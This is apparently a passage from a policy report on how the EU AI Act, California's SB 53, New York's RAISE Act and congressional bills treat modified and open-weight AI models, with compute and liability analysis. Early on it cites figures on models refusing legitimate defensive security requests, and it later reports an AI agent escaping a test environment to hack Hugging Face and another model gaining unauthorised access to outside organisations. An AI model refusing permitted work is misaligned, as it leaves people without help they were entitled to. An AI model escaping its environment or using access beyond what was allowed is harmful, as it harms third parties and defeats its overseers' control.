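Privacy is another strong argument for open weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. Few hospitals could run Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, but many could run a model with 8 or 30 billion parameters. Models of that size are also the cheapest for small teams to train, and they carry much less risk of serious misuse.

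The defensive argument for releasing weights is harder to assess because defence requires the same skills that make a model dangerous. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when it needed help with security work after a breach of its systems and the leading American models refused to help. The company turned to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model.

Such refusals are common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems against attack. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. A safety-focused model refused 19.5%, and an open one 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not remove the effect.

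Moonshot argues more broadly that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. It also thinks hacking ability should spread gradually, and the three-month gap behind closed models is meant to fit this view. The gap helps only if defenders use the time to find and fix flaws, and the owners of old, neglected software are the least likely to do so.

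The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need capable models that will do security work, but weaker evidence that everyone should be able to download one. GLM-5.2 was useful because it didn't refuse, and an attacker would value it for the same reason. AI companies could instead check who the defenders are and give them a version with fewer restrictions. A model already on the victim's own computers avoids three drawbacks of that approach: the company decides who qualifies, approval takes time that a victim may not have, and the victim must send evidence of the breach to an outside server.

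Filtering out specialised attack material does little to reduce an open model's value for research, competition and privacy, but it does make the model less useful for defence. A developer could reduce that loss by publishing the filtered model and offering the unfiltered one to verified defenders through its own service. Training two models is expensive, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions a related technique that can produce versions with and without the dangerous skill. Moonshot had trained an unfiltered checkpoint of K3.1 Pro anyway, to measure the effect of filtering.

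## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

The European Union's AI Act places its duties for AI models on the provider. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world, so it covers Moonshot and Cursor. But it does not specify who the provider is when one company trains another company's model further.

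In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, proposed treating a company that modifies a model as a provider if its own training used more than a third as much compute as the original model's. Training the mathematics agent used thousands of times less compute than that threshold, while training Composer 2 probably used about nine times more.

### Duties at two levels

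The first level covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many kinds of product. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this level, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

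The second level covers models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the duties at each level:

| Level | Compute figure | Provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | $10^{23}$ FLOP (indicative) | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere |
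| Model with systemic risk | $10^{25}$ FLOP (presumed) | All of the above; test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware against hackers |

Neither figure is decisive. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took $10^{24}$ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than $10^{23}$.

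A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as an argument, because it regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none. It can also designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as a systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

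The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so they matter in practice even though they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission calls someone who further trains another provider's model a downstream modifier. In principle, a modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because this is hard to judge, the Commission uses compute as an indicator:

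$$C_{\text{added}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. With a fixed threshold, whether a modifier became a provider could depend on the model's size, even if the data were the same. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold and expected the number to grow.

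Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If they can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP (about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$) for a systemic-risk model and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP (about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$) for any other. These are the lowest cutoffs the one-third rule can give for models above the two thresholds, so not knowing the original compute never raises a modifier's cutoff.

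A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier takes on all the safety duties.

A modified model can also reach the second level even if the original was below it. The $10^{25}$ figure applies to cumulative compute, so a developer who starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them. If the original took $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the modifier adds $5 \times 10^{24}$, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{25}$.

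The two tests can conflict. Suppose the original model took $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and a company adds $2 \times 10^{24}$. The new model's total is above $10^{25}$, but the company added only 22% of the original compute, so it would not normally count as the provider, and the original developer never reached $10^{25}$. The guidelines don't make clear who, if anyone, would have to notify the Commission. This gap exists only when the original took between $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP, because anyone who takes a smaller original past $10^{25}$ must have added more than a third.

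### Which compute counts

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, developers count all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data. For other general-purpose models, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

The broader total should therefore include rollouts. It is less clear whether the narrower total does, because only the update calculates corrections to the parameters. Generation takes $2N$ FLOP per token and the update takes $6N$, so leaving out generation would reduce the count by a quarter. But reinforcement learning cannot update anything without rollouts, so a regulator could reasonably count generation too.

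Developers can leave out the compute used to train a teacher model or to generate synthetic data that is publicly available. Ai2 has published the examples it used for SERA, so a team that trains on them would count only its own training run. The team can benefit from a teacher model that took a lot of compute to train while counting very little compute itself.

Faster, less precise arithmetic earns no discount, because every operation counts equally. This matters for Cursor, which used such arithmetic to train Composer.

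### The rule applied to five agents

The table applies the rule to five agents, using the earlier estimates of the compute each team added. The compute figures for the original models come from their active parameters and the amount of text they were trained on, about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3.

| Agent | Compute added (FLOP) | One third of the original (FLOP) | Added compute relative to the line |
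|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics agent | $6.7 \times 10^{19}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 1/8,600 |
| Travel-planning agent | $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 1/1,600 |
| SERA | $10^{21}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 1/2,300 |
| Composer 2 | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 9 times |
| Composer 2.5 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 17 times |

The 200 GPU-hour mathematics run cost about $276. Reaching the one-third threshold on the same chips would cost about $2.4 million, or about $140,000 under the fallback threshold used when the original model's training compute is unknown.

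Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) concludes that methods such as LoRA are unlikely to reach the threshold. This is true of typical runs, mainly because they use so few tokens. LoRA itself reduces compute per token by less than a third, so a very long run could still reach the threshold.

The rule also doesn't cover some modifications that could do serious harm. The $1 million that OpenAI assumed an attacker might spend on gpt-oss would pay for about 28% of the compute used to train it, which is below the one-third threshold. The experiment that partly restored filtered biology knowledge used about 1/1,800 of the original compute.

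The compute figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that a cheap modification significantly changed a model's systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, also concludes that compute is not the only possible trigger. But the Commission would first have to learn of the modification, and a team that relied on the compute figure would have no reason to report it.

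### Composer and the two thresholds

Cursor added about three times as much compute to Composer 2 as Moonshot had used for the base model, so it appears to have met the one-third criterion easily. The estimate may be too high, because Cursor's published shares may refer to chip time. Even if it were seven times too high, the added compute would be $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, still above the threshold. Also excluding rollout generation would reduce it to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just below the threshold. Composer 2.5 stays above the threshold even with both reductions.

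The second threshold is less certain, though Cursor can settle the question from its own records. The estimated totals for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are both above $10^{25}$ FLOP, but dividing the added compute by seven would put Composer 2 below that figure and Composer 2.5 only just above it.

If Composer 2 is a general-purpose model and passed $10^{25}$ FLOP, Cursor had to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. These duties would apply even though Cursor offers Composer only inside its own product, because a provider also puts a model on the market by building it into a product sold in the EU. The duties were already in force when Composer 2 came out in March 2026, although the Commission could not impose fines until August.

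Cursor could have argued that Composer 2 was not among the most advanced models. That would have been difficult to argue for coding, where the model scored between Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models on Cursor's own benchmark, but easier for other fields. No authority has publicly ruled on whether Cursor is a provider or whether Composer poses systemic risk.

### Whether a coding specialist is a general-purpose model

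None of these duties apply if Composer is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. The Commission's examples of specialised models include ones that only transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or predict the weather. A coding agent is not among them, and the Commission's guidelines class code as a kind of text.

Composer could be called specialised because Cursor trained and tested it for software work and sells it only for that purpose. Further training can also damage a model's other abilities, as imitation training did in Nvidia's experiments.

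The case that Composer is still a general-purpose model seems stronger. The Act defines such models by what they can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Composer began as Kimi K2.5, which is clearly general-purpose, and most of its later training was probably reinforcement learning, which tends to preserve other abilities. Software work is also broad, since an agent has to interpret vague requests, search the web and explain its decisions. Comparing Composer with Kimi K2.5 on subjects such as law, science and translation would provide better evidence, but Cursor's technical report contains no such tests.

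This question matters beyond Cursor because only a general-purpose model can fall into the systemic-risk category. If the Commission treated coding agents as specialised, a developer could argue that a model trained mainly for hacking was specialised too. If that argument succeeded, the Act's safety duties for models would not apply to it, however dangerous it was.

### Who answers for smaller modifications

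A team below the one-third threshold normally has no duties as a model provider, and the guidelines do not specify who, if anyone, is responsible for the modified model. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it did not make. A modifier that releases the model under its own name may be an exception.

This arrangement works badly for open-weight models. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. A company with a closed model can require reports and audits in its contracts, but Moonshot does not know who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. If nobody updates the documentation, companies that build on a modified model may rely on safety tests of a different version.

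Responsibility is also unclear when modifications accumulate. The guidelines do not specify whether a modifier must add up several small training runs, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. Responsibility is even harder to assign when several companies modify a model in turn. Three companies could each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, more than doubling the total without any of them exceeding the one-third threshold.

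When someone fine-tunes a model through an online service, the European Commission considers who controls the weights. OpenAI kept the weights when customers used its reinforcement fine-tuning service, which suggests that OpenAI was the modifier. A Tinker customer designs the training and can download the resulting weights, so the customer looks more like the modifier.

The amount of compute doesn't matter if the original developer has clearly excluded the European market. In that case, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider, even without further training.

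Teams below the one-third threshold may still have duties because of how people use their agents. The Act regulates finished AI systems separately from models, and it treats some uses, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. A small company that sells an agent for such a use will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, however little training it did.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to keep documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a European representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The reasoning is that an open release already reveals much of what the documentation would contain, but usually not which data the developer used.

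Publishing the weights is not enough to qualify. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the provider must also publish the model's architecture and explain how to use it. A provider loses the exemption in any of these situations:

- The model poses systemic risk.
- The licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.
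- The provider charges for commercial or large-scale use, or offers the model only through its own paid or advertising-funded website.
- Access requires personal data that the provider uses for anything other than the model's security.

A licence can require credit to the original developer and still qualify. The Kimi K2.5 licence may qualify because it only requires large commercial users to display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence requires companies above a revenue limit to reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model, which resembles the Commission's examples of disqualifying conditions.

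Kimi K3.1 Pro probably doesn't qualify for the exemption anyway. With 104 billion active parameters, it would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, about half of what Moonshot used to train the much smaller Kimi K2.5. If it is above that threshold, Moonshot has the full systemic-risk duties in Europe. But a customer who spent $18,500 training the model on Tinker would add less than 1/12,000 of the compute needed to become a provider.

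A provider can impose some safety conditions and keep the exemption. A licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. Providers may also verify the identity of people who download the model. Moonshot could therefore have banned cyberattacks in its licence and checked who was downloading the model without losing open-source status for those reasons.

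### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks and remove a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

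The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Companies that build on a model can use one of these channels to report its provider, which may help the office find violations it would not have looked for.

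The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents.

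The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two of those incidents, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

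Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible reason is that the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. But developers of systemic-risk models are supposed to manage the risks throughout development.

No publicly reported case involves a company that modified someone else's model, so the one-third rule remains untested. Starting with the largest developers is reasonable for a small office.

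### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU's AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It delayed most rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

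The amendments left the $10^{25}$ figure and the duties of model providers essentially unchanged. But it now matters more who counts as the provider, because the AI Office has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. The AI Office should supervise both Composer and the coding product if Cursor is the model's provider, but national authorities would normally supervise the product if Moonshot is still the provider.

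Providers also lack official technical standards for meeting their duties. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament updates. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead, but only official standards create a legal presumption of compliance.

### The dispute over raising $10^{25}$

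European governments and experts have urged the Commission to update the systemic-risk threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption.

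The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which fills in or updates parts of a law without reopening all of it. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass $10^{25}$ within months and Bertuzzi (2026) called the figure outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. There is no public sign that the Commission has changed the threshold since.

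The best legal argument for raising the threshold is that the Act defines a systemic-risk model as one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard should rise as the leading models improve. A fixed threshold gradually comes to cover models well behind the leaders, which also gives a small office more companies to supervise.

The argument against a higher threshold is that developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold, and either could justify lowering it as easily as raising it. A model that can attack a company's network also remains just as dangerous when newer models are better at it.

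Raising the threshold would also have side effects. At $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to Composer 2 but would probably still apply to Composer 2.5. At $10^{26}$ FLOP, it would apply to neither. At that level it would also not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro if Moonshot trained it on about as much text as Kimi K2.5, even though open models' hacking ability has grown quickly. Developers of open models below the new threshold could also regain the open-source exemption if their licences qualify.

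The Commission could raise the compute threshold and designate particular dangerous models below it. That would be sensible, but the February note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Designation also requires the Commission to find and assess each model itself, whereas under the compute threshold developers must come forward themselves.

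## American laws and bills on frontier models

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers who have themselves used about $10^{26}$ FLOP or more to train a model, which excludes the small teams and Cursor's work on Composer 2.5.

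### One test for the model, another for the developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The bill defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

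The duties apply to frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started training, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the $10^{26}$ test. If the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

New York copied these definitions almost word for word when it amended the RAISE Act through Senate bill *S. 8828*. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also used the $10^{26}$ figure, requiring developers to report larger training runs to the federal government.

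### Whether a modifier inherits the original compute

Suppose a company trains a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and publishes the weights, and a small team fine-tunes a copy with $10^{21}$ FLOP. The modified copy is still a frontier model because its total compute includes the original run, but the team is not a frontier developer because its own training used only 1/100,000 of the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold.

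Under the text of the California law, it is fairly clear that a developer who modifies a model does not inherit its original training compute and has to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP with its own training to count as a frontier developer. A regulator could argue that anyone who builds on a frontier model has "used" the compute that went into it, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, and those count the original training run. But every frontier model meets those specifications by definition, so this reading would make the words about what the person has used redundant, a result courts generally avoid. The California Legislature also recorded that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

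The table applies this to several cases, using the earlier compute estimates for the real models.

| Case | Developer's own compute (FLOP) | Total with the base model (FLOP) | Frontier model? | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics agent | $6.7 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | No | No |
| Composer 2.5 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ | No | No |
| Small team fine-tunes a very large open model (invented) | $10^{21}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes | No |
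| Second company extends a first company's model (invented) | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes | No |
| Cursor and SpaceXAI's larger model | about $4 \times 10^{26}$ | about $4 \times 10^{26}$ | Probably | Probably |

The dispute over inherited compute doesn't affect Composer 2.5, because its total is less than two fifths of the threshold even with the inherited compute included. In Europe, by contrast, Cursor probably became the model's provider, because the compute it added was far more than a third of the amount used to train the original model.

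The fourth case is a gap in the law. If the first company used $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the second added $5 \times 10^{25}$, the result is a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody has a frontier developer's duties. New York's law partly closes this gap because it defines a person to include a group "acting in concert". Two companies that planned the split would count as one developer there, but not if they had never spoken, such as when one publishes weights and the other downloads them.

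The larger model that Cursor began training with SpaceXAI is different because the companies are training it from scratch. If the estimate is right, the law will cover the model's developer, which will count as large because of SpaceX's revenue. As in Europe, a company could still argue that a coding model is too specialised for the law to cover.

The threshold probably also excludes the strongest open-weight models. To reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 160 trillion tokens, more than five times what it used for Kimi K2.5. Unless its reinforcement learning used an extraordinary amount of compute, Kimi K3.1 Pro is not a frontier model under SB 53, and neither its developer nor anyone who modifies it has duties under the law.

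### What covered developers must do

Both laws mainly require disclosure. Neither requires a licence or lets the state block a release on safety grounds.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new or substantially modified model, including its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
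| Warn an authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large ones | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each model | Large ones | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
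| File a statement of ownership and contacts, and help pay for the regulator | Large ones | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking the main duties | Large ones | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue, such as a well-funded start-up, has to publish basic facts and report incidents, but neither law's main penalty clause applies to it. California does let employees of any frontier developer sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger.

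Both states define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition would therefore exclude a large theft in which a criminal closely directs the model. It would also exclude an agent wiping one company's files, unless the damage passed $1 billion.

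Earlier versions of both laws would have gone further. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments made to SB 53 in response to opposition dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

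According to the law firm Willkie (2025), New York's original bill covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a method called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. SERA also learned from another model's outputs, but its cost of a few thousand dollars would have been far below that threshold. The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

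Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the law into line with California's and removed the distillation clause. They also gave the Department of Financial Services authority to write rules, including further reporting requirements. The department could use this authority to make New York's law stricter over time, but not to change the statute's definition of a frontier developer.

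### Open weights and modified copies

SB 53 covers the release of open weights, though it has no separate rules for them, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying. A large developer that published a frontier model's weights would have to assess the catastrophic risks under its framework and publish a summary of the assessment. Since the definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable harm from deployment, the assessment should also consider what people could do after removing the safeguards. New York's definitions have the same effect.

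Under both laws, developers may also disregard the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. This limits an excuse that developers of open models often use. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, for example, relied partly on what other open models could already do, and the state laws don't allow that comparison for this kind of risk.

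The laws are less effective once someone has modified a downloaded model. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version, but anyone else who releases one does not have to. As in Europe, users of the modified version may then have only a report on the original model.

It is also unclear who must report an incident. Both laws require a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", which may or may not include a copy modified by someone else. In the memo that accompanied the original signing, Hochul expected some reports about modified models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo, under which a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. The reporting section of the amended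 law doesn't include that language.

New York's RAISE Act preserves a large frontier developer's defence that another person was responsible for the harm, which could include whoever modified the model. This defence doesn't make the modifier liable under the Act, and the Act gives victims no right to sue. Victims would have to rely on other law, such as negligence law.

### Three proposals in Congress

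By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for regulating frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the main powers they would grant. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

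| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or outside use |

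The comparison focuses on these powers and omits the compute and revenue triggers and how the bills treat open weights. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, which gives some indication of whom the sponsors had in mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. Companies above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, ArcaMax reported.

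Under the June draft, a team with little revenue would have had no duties even if it had trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. But the draft defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws did. Its definition did not require anyone to have been harmed, so a developer might have had to report a close call.

Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July, with duties that increased with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model descriptions, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among those duties. The bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte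 has not formally joined it. The change matters for SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would suit open-weight models in one way, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. But a developer in Beijing could publish weights on a Chinese website without American approval. American officials probably have more power over American hosts and cloud companies than over such a release.

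The SAFE AI Act draft would give the government the widest powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

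That liability rule could matter a great deal for custom agents. Suppose a company downloads an open model and trains it to manage servers, and the agent deletes a third party's data. The original developer supplied most of the model's abilities, but the company chose the reward that may have taught it to skip a safety check. Holding only the original developer responsible would penalise it for later training it did not control. But if the law treated everyone who modifies a model as a developer, a team that spent $276 could face a claim far larger than its assets.

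A sensible rule would base liability on whose choices caused the failure, but that is hard to establish without training records and tests of the model before and after training. Liability for unintended actions might also do little about deliberate misuse, where the agent does what its user wanted.

Whether the licensing and testing rules apply to developers who modify existing models depends on the definitions that Congress adopts. If Congress copies California's test, which is based on what a developer has personally spent, even a heavily altered model can be exempt. If the rules cover anyone who releases a model with certain abilities, a small team could need approval after a cheap fine-tuning run on a strong open model. The second approach would cover more of the risk, but the regulator would have to deal with many more developers, including university groups that may not know the rules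 apply to them.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to a November account by the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

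The list includes developers of closed models and of open ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. The commitments may extend to Cursor's Composer because SpaceX now owns Cursor, but neither company had made them when Composer 2.5 came out.

The accord leaves out the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the training services Thinking Machines and Fireworks, the hosting platform Hugging Face, and Ai2. An auditor at OpenAI could examine how the company tests a model before releasing its weights, but could not see what a customer on Tinker later does with them.

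The accord may still help indirectly. If auditors develop good methods for testing what fine-tuning does to a model, smaller developers could adopt those methods, though the accord, a voluntary agreement among six companies, does not require them to.

### Whether small developers should be exempt

The main argument for exempting small developers is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs people to write a safety framework, assess risks and deal with auditors whether it has 20 employees or 20,000. This is a minor expense for a large lab, but it could cost a start-up more than training its model. Heavy requirements would then protect the largest companies from competition. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, defended its tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", Ripon Advance reports.

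Exemptions also let a regulator concentrate on the models most likely to have new dangerous abilities. Thousands of people fine-tune open models, mostly for harmless purposes, and few could do anything catastrophic with the result. Reviewing all of these models would leave the regulator less time for the few companies whose next model might be able to attack a well-defended network.

One objection to revenue thresholds is that harm doesn't necessarily rise with revenue. Restoring some of the biology knowledge that researchers had filtered out of a model took 34 GPU-hours, and ordinary agent training has weakened models' refusals at little cost. Revenue is an especially poor guide to the harm open-weight models could do, because a developer can earn almost nothing from a free model that millions of people use. Criminal groups also will not report their revenue to a regulator.

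Revenue is also a poor measure of whether a company can afford to comply. At the October 2026 H100 price, $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $190 million, so any developer that uses that much compute itself already has a lot of money to spend. The compute test already excludes teams with a few thousand dollars, so the $500 million revenue test instead benefits companies with large investments and few sales. The $50 million floor in the June draft would have released some of these companies from every duty. A test based on spending would suit them better.

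The case for exempting small teams from expensive duties is much stronger than the case for exempting them from all duties. Reporting a serious incident and stating which base model an agent came from both take little effort. Neither would stop a determined attacker, but both could help other users of the same model find out about a fault. SB 53 already encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

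The California Legislature anticipated that its exemption might not last. It acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could then need further legislation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had advised the state in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to plan for changing both the level of a threshold and the quantity it measures.

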